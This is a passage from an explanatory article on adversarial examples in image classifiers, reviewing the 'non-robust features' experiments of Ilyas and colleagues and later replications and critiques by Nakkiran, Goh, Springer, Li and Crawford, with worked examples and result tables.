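The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. With this scaling, a feature's usefulness is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if the feature always equals the label. If a feature is negatively correlated with the label, flipping its sign makes it useful.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if:

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where δ ranges over Δ(x)

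Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, such as all those within a budget ε, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Under attack, its average agreement with the label therefore becomes negative, so on average the feature points to the wrong class instead of just losing its information.

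Ordinary training does not account for γ, a feature's usefulness under attack. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, a feature with weight w and usefulness ρ lowers the loss by w · ρ, whatever its γ. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget, which penalises weight on features that the attacker can reverse.

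### A worked example with two features

A hypothetical classifier uses two independent features, each normally distributed around a mean that depends on the class. Feature 1 has a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature 2 has means of only ±0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.2 (an ℓ∞ budget).

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
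|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy alone | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy alone, under attack | 79% | 2% |

The usefulness of feature 1 is its mean divided by the square root of its average square: 1 / √(1² + 1²) ≈ 0.71. The same calculation for feature 2 gives 0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.89. Accuracy is the share of a bell curve's area on the correct side of zero, which depends on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero. The distance is 1 standard deviation for feature 1, which gives 84% accuracy, and 2 for feature 2, which gives 98%.

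The attack moves the mean of feature 1 from 1 to 0.8, which hardly matters. But it also moves the mean of feature 2 from 0.1 to −0.1, so feature 2 now predicts the wrong class as reliably as it used to predict the right one.

The most accurate classifier uses both features, with a weight of 1 on feature 1 and 40 on feature 2. Much of that difference compensates for the small values of feature 2; per standard deviation, the weights are 1 and 2. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time on ordinary inputs and 7.6% of the time under attack. Adding feature 2 to a classifier that uses only feature 1 raises ordinary accuracy by about 15 points, so a designer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy would have reason to add it, but it lowers accuracy under attack by about 71 points.

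Deep networks do not choose their weights by this formula, so the example shows only the incentive. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) study how networks learn the features and prove that, for a structured model of the data, standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature.

### Training on images with only robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training images should produce a robust classifier without any special training method. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an already robust network as a filter. They worked with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and with ResNet-50, a standard image network of 50 layers:

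1. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that budget changes each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels.
2. For each training image x, they took a second training image at random and altered it by gradient descent for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to x. They put no limit on how far the second image could move.
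3. They gave the altered image the label of x and collected all such images into a new, "robustified" training set.
4. They trained a fresh network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

The features of the random starting image are unrelated to the label of x, so any feature that the robust network does not use should be useless in the new set. This assumes that matching the robust network's features does not change the other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

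| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images gave substantial robustness, while the same training on the control images gave almost none. A weak attack could have produced the same figures, so Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a second loss function, but accuracy never fell by more than another two points. They also got the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encode the filter's parameters.

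The experiment rules out the claim that a standard ingredient, such as the ResNet design or the usual training algorithm, makes a classifier easy to evade whatever the data. Still, the new network's 48% is well below the 82% that adversarial training reaches at the same budget. The new network kept 62% accuracy on robustified versions of the test images and 77% on its own training images. Part of the gap therefore comes from imperfect generalisation and part from the difference between robustified and natural images.

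Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks and found a wider gap. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training. At 8/255, it kept 2.0%, compared with 61.6%. The larger budget permits changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the largest that Ilyas and colleagues tested. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a network trained on the robustified images still learns non-robust features from them, so the filter had not removed those features as thoroughly as intended.

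The control set's images mostly resembled the random starting picture rather than the picture whose label they carried, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of normal test images correctly.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The best-known experiments in the paper isolate this effect. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and used it to alter every training image. For each image, they picked a target class, ran a targeted PGD attack for 100 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the results look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these relabelled images and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

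They built two such sets, which differ in how they chose the target:

- **Random targets.** Each image gets a class drawn at random from all ten. About one image in ten keeps its true label by chance, but every wrong label is just as common, so the visible content tells the new network nothing about the label.
- **Deterministic targets.** Each image gets the next class in the numbering, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog becomes a "frog". The visible content now predicts the assigned label perfectly, but a network that learns the visible rule will call a normal photograph of a cat a deer.

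They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes behind the nine groups are breeds of dog, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test set keeps those proportions. But that answer would not score well on either relabelled set, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and the deterministic rule gives the label "dog" to one of the smaller groups.

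The result is easy to reproduce. The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the paper, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, both initially sceptical, independently rebuilt the mislabelled sets and found the effect. No replication attempt failed. In the 2026 replication, the figure for random targets is almost identical to the original. The figure for deterministic targets is ten points lower, but still more than three times what guessing would give.

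Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set other researchers collected later. The network trained on random targets scored 55% and the one trained on deterministic targets scored 44%, so the effect does not depend on the heavily used CIFAR-10 test set.

### Why the deterministic set is the stronger test

When the target labels are chosen at random, the new network might still learn from robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that is robust because the attacker can shift it by only 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's correlation with the new label is 0. But the attack shifts the feature by 0.1 towards the new label every time, which creates a correlation of 0.1 that a network could learn and use on real photographs.

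This can't happen with deterministic targets. Swapping the labels gives the feature a correlation of −1 with the new label, and the attack raises that only to −0.9. A network that relied on the feature would classify normal cats as dogs and normal dogs as cats. Any success on the original test set must therefore come from features that the attack reversed.

The two-feature example behaves the same way. If we swap all the labels and shift each measurement by 0.2 towards its new label, the mean of feature 1 is 0.8 on the wrong side for the new label, while the mean of feature 2 moves from 0.1 on the wrong side to 0.1 on the right side. The best classifier for this data has weights of −0.8 and 40. It is right 93% of the time on ordinary inputs with the correct labels, even though every label in its training data was wrong.

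Ilyas and colleagues checked which rule their networks had learned by also scoring them against the shifted labels, where "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat. The network trained on deterministic targets matched the true label on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label on 16.2%. They then rebuilt the training set, using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. Small changes rarely alter such a network's prediction, so these perturbations should contain little that predicts the new label. A classifier trained on this version learned the visible rule, matching the true label on 5.8% of test images and the shifted label on 65.5%. The effect therefore depends on perturbations that change an ordinary network's prediction, and relabelling and slightly altering the images is not enough to produce it.

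The deterministic set also addresses a gap in the formal definitions. The sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part has no predictive value. An attack on such a sum would reverse only the fragile part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to associate it with the wrong class and fail on the test set.

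### How a perturbation can carry information about a whole dataset

Faint changes to a picture of a cat can help to teach a network what deer look like. For a linear classifier, the reason is simple. Training that starts with all weights at zero builds the weights by adding multiples of the training images from one class and subtracting multiples of those from the other. An attacker who wants to move the score then adds or subtracts a scaled copy of the weights, so every perturbation contains a weighted sum of the training images. If a second linear classifier is trained on the perturbations alone, with their target labels, its weights point in the same direction as those of the first, and without a constant term the two classifiers give the same answers.

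*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a similar result for simple neural networks. The proof assumes two classes, an attack that takes a single gradient step, and a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose parameters hardly change during training, but it makes no assumption about the data. Under these conditions, each perturbation points, up to a bounded error, along a weighted sum of all the training examples, where each example's label determines its sign. A second network trained on the perturbations agrees with the first on any input far enough from both networks' decision boundaries, provided that two simpler functions that approximate the networks also agree there. Under further conditions, the same holds when the perturbations are added to mislabelled images.

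The proof requires a network width that grows with the square of the number of input values, and practical image networks have many layers, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy. Experiments of the same kind have since reached higher accuracy than the original ones. Kumano and colleagues cite 77% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on MNIST for networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples.

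Under the theorem, the second network copies the first even if the first is wrong. The perturbations pass on whatever the first network learned. If it had learned to recognise camels by the sand around them, the perturbations that make it classify other animals as camels could also teach the second network to associate sand with camels.

### Transfer between network designs

The theory also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks have learned the same faint patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns for one also reverses them for the other, even if the networks differ in design.

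To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the deterministic set made with ResNet-50. A design that does well on the original test images after this training must be good at learning the patterns that ResNet-50 uses. They then trained the same five designs normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled them. The designs that had learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often. The relationship also held when an attack counted as a success only if the second network gave the specific wrong class the attacker wanted.

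Five designs is a small sample, and a third factor, such as general similarity to ResNet-50, could drive both measurements. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) later built adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. When the original team added this set to its plot, the point fell on the same trend line.

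### The two-Gaussian model: a mismatch of distances

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out the theory for a case they could analyse mathematically. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. The two clouds have opposite centres, μ and −μ, and the same spread, which a covariance matrix Σ describes. The most accurate classifier is:

sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

The two-feature example is this model with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances 1 and 0.0025. Dividing each mean by its variance gives the weights 1 and 40.

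Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, the classifier in effect measures every change by its Mahalanobis distance, which is relative to the spread of the data in that direction. A shift of 0.1 is 2 standard deviations in feature 2 but only a tenth of one in feature 1, yet both shifts use the same amount of the attacker's ℓ2 budget. The attacker can therefore make a change that is small in ℓ2 distance but large in Mahalanobis distance. In the model, a non-robust feature amounts to this mismatch between the two distances.

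A theorem in the paper puts a number on the mismatch. Suppose the attacker tries to raise the loss but pays a penalty for larger changes, with C as the price. If σᵢ is the variance in direction i, the attack raises the average loss, up to a constant factor, by:

Σᵢ (Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1))² − d

For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. With C = 4 and two directions, it is 1.56 if both variances are 1 and 3.44 if they are 1.5 and 0.5. The loss measures how improbable an input looks as a member of its own class, and μ does not appear in the formula, so the theorem does not directly give an error rate.

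A second theorem describes what happens when the classifier trains against an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. It still learns the true centres, but it replaces the true covariance Σ with a larger one:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

I is the identity matrix, which represents equal variance in every direction, and λ shrinks as the budget grows. The formula increases variance proportionally more in the directions where it was smallest, so the classifier gives those directions less weight. In the two-feature example, λ = 10 corresponds to an average budget of about 0.31. The variances the classifier uses become 1.19 and 0.117, and the two weights become almost equal. The classifier's ordinary accuracy drops from 98.7% to 86%, while its accuracy under the earlier ℓ∞ attack rises from 7.6% to 76%.

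This kind of training also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line joining the two centres. In the example, the angle between them falls from 83 to 40 degrees, and a third theorem proves the improvement for the worst-case position of the centres. This may be why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people, since a step along them moves an input more directly towards the other class.

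A classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe another arrangement of data in which some boundary is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile boundary on this data, and only robust training produces the better one.

### What follows from the experiments

In their reply to the invited comments, Engstrom and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In the first, adversarial examples exploit a classifier's sensitivity to directions that are useless for classifying normal images. In the second, adversarial examples reverse features that the classifier uses because they help it classify normal images. In the first world, a network trained on the mislabelled sets would learn only useless patterns and fail on normal photographs. Such a network actually succeeds, so at least some of the patterns that standard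 attacks add to images are enough to classify new images well above chance, without any help from the visible content.

Removing faults such as overfitting will therefore not eliminate adversarial examples, because these predictive patterns would still be useful to a classifier without such faults. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that if a network relies on patterns people can't see, an explanation that shows only visible patterns leaves out part of what the network uses.

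The experiments do not establish that every adversarial example works like this. A network can learn from a training set even if only some of its examples are informative, so the 63.3% accuracy does not measure the share of perturbations that contain useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues say that vulnerability may have other causes, and Nakkiran's non-transferable examples, which exploit faults of a particular classifier, illustrate one. The team also does not attribute vulnerability to the data alone, because only some network designs may be able to learn a pattern that is present in the images.

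The experiments also do not show that the patterns are spurious. They test whether a pattern predicts the label on new images, mostly from the same source, and whether a small perturbation can reverse it. Faint bars on a bird's feathers could pass both tests, but so could a faint trace left by the cameras that bird photographers prefer, which would be spurious because it is not part of the bird. The scores on CIFAR-10.1 suggest that the patterns still predict the label when the source changes modestly, which is some evidence against the idea that they are all accidents of one collection. Finding out which patterns are spurious would require breaking the link between the incidental features and the label while keeping the object the same, and neither the robustified set nor the mislabelled sets do that.

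## Whether non-robust features are real, spurious or faults of one model

A new network trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples learns nothing useful, which shows that an attack can succeed without any pattern that other networks use. Researchers have since disagreed about how common such attacks are. They also disagree about whether the patterns that other attacks reverse come from parts of the object, coincidences in the dataset, or cues that help only under one way of training.

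### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

A standard targeted attack follows the gradient towards the target class, which can add real traits of that class to the image. Planes usually appear against the sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. A network trained on many such pictures could learn to associate blue with planes, a correlation that holds in the dataset but is spurious.

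To keep such traits out, Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10 as the target f, and ten more networks fᵢ of the same design from different random starting parameters. The attack then lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

The first term pulls the target network towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. If making the dog bluer moves all eleven networks towards "plane", it lowers the first term but raises the second. The search therefore favours changes that affect only the target network.

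The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5.

| | PGD, ℓ∞ | New attack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | New attack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Produces the same wrong class in a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on the examples: matches the true label | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
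| After training on the examples: matches the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The attack did not use the new network in the second row, so the result is not specific to the ten networks used in the search. For the last two rows, Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with deterministic targets, where every cat is labelled "deer". A network trained on the new examples learned only this visible rule and classified normal cats as deer. Crawford and colleagues later confirmed this with ResNet-50. Accuracy on normal images fell from 33.4% to 7.8% with deterministic targets and from 62.0% to 11.3% with random ones, close to chance in both cases.

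Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, accept the result, which does not conflict with their claim that some adversarial examples reverse useful features. They also argue that PGD does more than leak a little useful signal, because networks trained on their deterministic set rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones. This argument is less secure, because the networks did so on the team's own set and in Nakkiran's ℓ2 replication but not in the ℓ∞ replication, where the network's predictions followed the visible rule far more often than they matched the true label (40.4% against 23.7%).

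Nakkiran's success rates also show that such faults are common. For almost every image tested, some change within the budget fools one network but barely affects another. A fault of this kind is not a spurious feature, because it has no correlation with the label. Collecting images of cows on beaches and camels on grass probably would not remove it.

### A fragile classifier trained on robust data

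Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1, plus random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. One training label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels would give the same answer after any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image.

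The network was still robust after a single pass through the data. It became vulnerable later, when it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels. Its output has to change steeply over a very short distance if it is to label one white image "black" and that image's neighbours "white". Engstrom's group welcomes the example as a demonstration that overfitting can cause vulnerability, and points out that networks trained on these images stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting.

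Nakkiran raises a more basic objection, that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For every robust feature, there is another function that has the same value on all real data but that an attacker can easily change. For example, one could take the average brightness of an image and add a term that is zero on every image that ever occurs and enormous on slightly altered versions of those images. The result is useful and non-robust by definition, whatever the data look like. The existence of non-robust features alone therefore explains nothing, and the theory depends on the experiments, which test what networks actually learn.

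Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in linear models, where they are easy to inspect. If a linear feature has weights a, its usefulness under attack is:

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

The numerator ‖a‖\* is the most an attacker can shift the weighted sum per unit of budget, and ‖a‖_Σ is the sum's standard deviation over the data. A feature is fragile if the attacker can move it a long way compared with its natural variation. Goh took the main directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs vary and computed both terms for each. The fine-detail directions were fragile but less useful. No single direction was both clearly useful and clearly fragile.

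Adding up many weak, fragile directions did produce such a feature. For example, if 100 uncorrelated directions have equal variance and each has a correlation of only 0.05 with the label, their sum has a correlation of 0.5, because the covariance with the label grows 100-fold while the standard deviation grows only tenfold. This makes it harder to say whether a non-robust feature is core or spurious, since one sum could mix traces of fur with traces of a camera.

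### Visible signal in the mislabelled training sets

The original team recognised that a network trained on random targets might partly learn from visible patterns that the attack has shifted slightly towards the new label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how large this effect might be. Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, whose robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 can be checked exactly. Goh then trained a second linear classifier on each mislabelled set, using only those ten features.

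With random targets, the classifier using only robust features reached 23.5% on normal test images. Goh compares this with 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report that figure for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so the robust features alone recover about a quarter of the gain over guessing. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since a deep robust network might extract more. With deterministic targets, the same classifier scored 6.81%, below guessing, which supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that the deterministic set is the stronger test.

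Useful patterns can still be spurious, as another comment in the exchange shows. Engstrom and colleagues report that Eric Wallace trained networks on a model's mistakes, or on its answers to pictures from an unrelated dataset, and that these networks also did well on the real test set. So a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial perturbation. In their reply, the original team suggests that a moderately accurate model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs too, which helps it on a test set where frogs do tend to appear on green backgrounds.

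The original team cites this as support for its theory, since the second network learns the first one's features. But a green background is a standard example of a spurious feature, and it passes the test as easily as a cue from the frog itself. In the same exchange, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer go further and treat non-robust features as a special case of the superficial correlations that make models fail under distribution shift. That would follow if the faint patterns stopped predicting the label when the data source changed, but they still predicted it fairly well on CIFAR-10.1.

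### Faint patterns as parts of visible ones

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can alter such a part with a small change that leaves the whole animal recognisable. They contrast these with non-robust features that respond to artefacts of the dataset, unconnected with any robust pattern, which they say might be called spurious correlations.

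To test this, they ran classifiers that should use only non-robust features on test images in which only robust features should be informative. If the faint patterns were separate artefacts, the classifiers would have nothing to use in these images. They trained the classifiers on mislabelled sets and made the test images with the robustifying procedure, using networks adversarially trained at various ℓ2 budgets as filters. They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on small versions of the nine-animal ImageNet pictures.

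| Training set | Normal test images | Filter ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deterministic targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Nine animals, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Nine animals, deterministic targets | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

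The rows for deterministic targets matter most, because leaked visible signal could explain the others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in these rows is only 1 to 4 points above the 10% expected from guessing. But the visible patterns pull these classifiers towards wrong answers, so accuracy should have been below 10% if the non-robust features were artefacts unconnected to the true classes. The result is clearer for the animal pictures, where accuracy is about twice the 11% expected from guessing if the classes were equally common.

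The test is valid only if the filter removed everything except robust features. Crawford's group later found that robustified training images still contain non-robust features, so some of the accuracy may come from these, which could include artefacts. Crawford's group instead takes their presence as support for Springer's view, because if a robust feature is made of many non-robust parts, a filter cannot remove the parts and keep the whole.

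A robust feature can also be spurious. A water background stays recognisable when an attacker can make only tiny changes to the pixels, and faint ripples are a small part of that background. A network that uses the ripples to recognise waterbirds would fit Springer's account, even though both the ripples and the water are spurious. The experiment suggests that some faint patterns are parts of larger visible ones, but not that the larger patterns are part of the animal.

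Springer and colleagues also predicted from their account that attacks computed on a slightly robust network would transfer better. If "dog" can be recognised from many interchangeable small parts, two ordinary networks may rely on different parts while sharing the larger patterns. Attacks did transfer better, and targeted attacks transferred far better when the source network had been adversarially trained at ε ≈ 1/16. Strong adversarial training made transfer worse again. An attack may therefore fail to transfer because the second network uses other parts of the dog, rather than because the first network has a fault.

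### Whether the patterns help other kinds of learning

All the experiments so far train networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways. They added three methods that learn from images without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly.
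- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a picture.

Li's group built robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They trained a network on each version with each of four methods, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation and measured its accuracy on normal test images. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with natural training images to get the "relative usefulness" of the features. The overall score is the lowest value across the four methods.

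On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although the non-robust features reached 0.645 under ordinary supervised training. Conversely, non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under supervised learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning, and compare them to backdoor patterns, which also produce a label without meaning anything.

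The design makes a low score likely whatever the faint patterns are. Each picture in the non-robust set visibly shows one thing but carries a label that fits only a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5. Representing that perturbation does little to help a method that never sees the labels, because nearly everything the method must match, fill in or restore is visible content. It would neglect a faint but real marking on a feather as well as camera noise.

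Part of the poor transfer also comes from how Li's group built the attack. Their standard attack on the contrastive loss lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler version, which only pushes the internal representation away from that of the original picture, lowered it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. Li's group acknowledges that the separation between the kinds of learning is not absolute.

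A shortcut in this sense also differs from a spurious feature. Li's group tests whether a pattern survives a change of training method, whereas a spurious feature is one that fails when the data source changes. Faint bars on a bird's feathers could fail Li's test and still help identify the species. A spurious feature such as the blue sky behind a plane could pass, because all four methods would tend to produce models that represent the sky.

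### Scoring an attack with retrained networks

If attackers can use both patterns in the data and faults of one model, it would help to know which of them a given attack has used. Crawford and colleagues propose a measure for this. They call an adversarial example an adversarial bug if it works without adding or removing any feature of the data, and they look for bugs as follows:

1. They attack a network and keep only the altered images that change its answer.
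2. They train four more networks with the same design, data and procedure but different random starting parameters, and average the four sets of class probabilities.
3. They compute how far this average moves between the original image and the altered one.
4. They divide the result by the typical distance between normal images of the two classes involved.

For step 3 they use the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q. This distance is the square root of ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m is the average of p and q. It equals 0 when p and q are identical. A final score near 0 means that the retrained networks barely responded to the attack, and a score of 1 means that they responded as if the image had been replaced with a normal one of the other class.

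Suppose the four networks give every normal cat image a 95% probability of "cat" and 5% of "dog", and the reverse for every normal dog image. If an attack on a cat image lowers their average probability of "cat" to 90%, its score is just under 0.10. If it completely fools one of the four networks, the average falls to 72.5% and the score is 0.32. If it fools two, the score is 0.54. So with a cut-off of 0.10, only attacks that barely affect the other networks count as bugs.

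The group ran targeted PGD for 100 steps on four CIFAR-10 networks, each trained differently. Each cell of the table lists accuracy under attack, followed by the share of successful attacks that score below 0.10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training | Robustified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5%; 64.3% | 79.1%; 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7%; 39.6% | 7.5%; 16.2% | 83.2%; – | 42.2%; 40.3% |
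| 5/255 | 0.7%; 14.5% | 0.7%; 3.8% | 78.8%; 42.8% | 9.3%; 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.7%; 0.2% | 0.6%; 0.2% | 61.6%; 36.6% | 2.0%; 9.6% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network look like bugs at the smallest perturbation budget, but almost none do at 8/255. Crawford's group infers that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, and that gradient attacks tend to use features once the budget is large enough. For the adversarially trained network, the share of bugs doesn't fall to 3.5% until the budget reaches 32/255.

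Bugs still exist at larger budgets, despite the 0.2% figure. Every change allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran found non-transferring examples at 8/255 for nearly every image by searching for them. Ordinary PGD keeps lowering its loss after the network's prediction changes, and it has usually altered patterns that other networks share by the time it stops. The score therefore depends on the example an attack ends on, and a different attack on the same network could give a very different score.

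### What agreement between retrained networks can establish

The measure assumes that retrained networks respond to patterns in the data rather than to the faults of any one network. Crawford's group cites two tests in support. In the first, a new network learned almost nothing from examples built not to transfer. The second used random augmentations, the same flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. A real pattern should survive them, because training favours features that do.

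The group attacked test images at 16/255 and then randomly augmented the results. Ordinary PGD examples were still classified as the attacker's class 95.1% of the time. For examples built not to transfer, that figure was only 3.9%, and 85.7% returned to their true class. This large difference suggests that bugs depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. But the non-transferring examples also had to meet a harder objective, fooling one network while leaving several others correct. Some of their fragility may come from that construction, so an accidental bug found by ordinary PGD could be less fragile.

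A fault can also be common to all the networks. The four extra networks have the same design, training procedure and training images as the network under attack. If that design handles some arrangement of pixels badly, all five may fail together, and the measure will wrongly count the fault as a feature of the data. Shared label errors could have the same effect. With Nakkiran's black and white squares, networks trained on the same images would all have to fit the same wrong labels and might develop overlapping weak points unrelated to the difference between black and white.

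A real feature can also look like a bug. If one network relies on a dog's nose and the others rely on its ears, an attack on the nose may hardly affect the others. The group chose convolutional networks partly because earlier work had found that retrained copies of them draw very similar boundaries between classes. They accept that the assumption may fail where training runs differ a lot, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum. Using networks of other designs, or ones trained on separate data, would reduce the risk of mistaking a shared fault for a feature but increase the risk of missing a real pattern that only some networks learn.

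Even a perfect version of the measure would not separate core features from spurious ones. Five networks trained on cows in meadows can all learn to recognize cows by the grass. An attack that alters the grass would then affect all five and score high, because the correlation is in the training data.

### Removing bugs without making features more robust

Crawford's group found that bugs tend to lie in narrow dips of the loss, where a small random change to the image is enough to undo the attack. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters w whose neighbours also have a low loss:

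minimise over w the average of max L(w + v, x, y), where ‖v‖ < ρ

It resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change v applies to the parameters rather than the image. Other researchers had found that the method gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy, and had suggested that it encourages networks to learn more robust features.

The scores suggest a different explanation. At 1/255, sharpness-aware training raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. On a second dataset, of street photographs of house numbers, that share fell from 34.7% to 0.2% at 3/255. To test whether the features had changed, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that would both alter what the retrained networks detect and fool the target. On CIFAR-10, its average ℓ2 length was 0.38 after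 ordinary training, 0.38 after sharpness-aware training and 1.61 after adversarial training.

One kind of training can remove many bugs and leave the fragile features as fragile as before. This is some of the best evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct, since the training would be expected to reduce both if they had a single cause. Smoother training alone is also a limited defense, because accuracy still fell to 0.6% at 8/255.

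### Why robustified images do not give full robustness

Training on the original robustified images gave much less robustness than adversarial training. Researchers later questioned the size of the effect and the reason for the shortfall.

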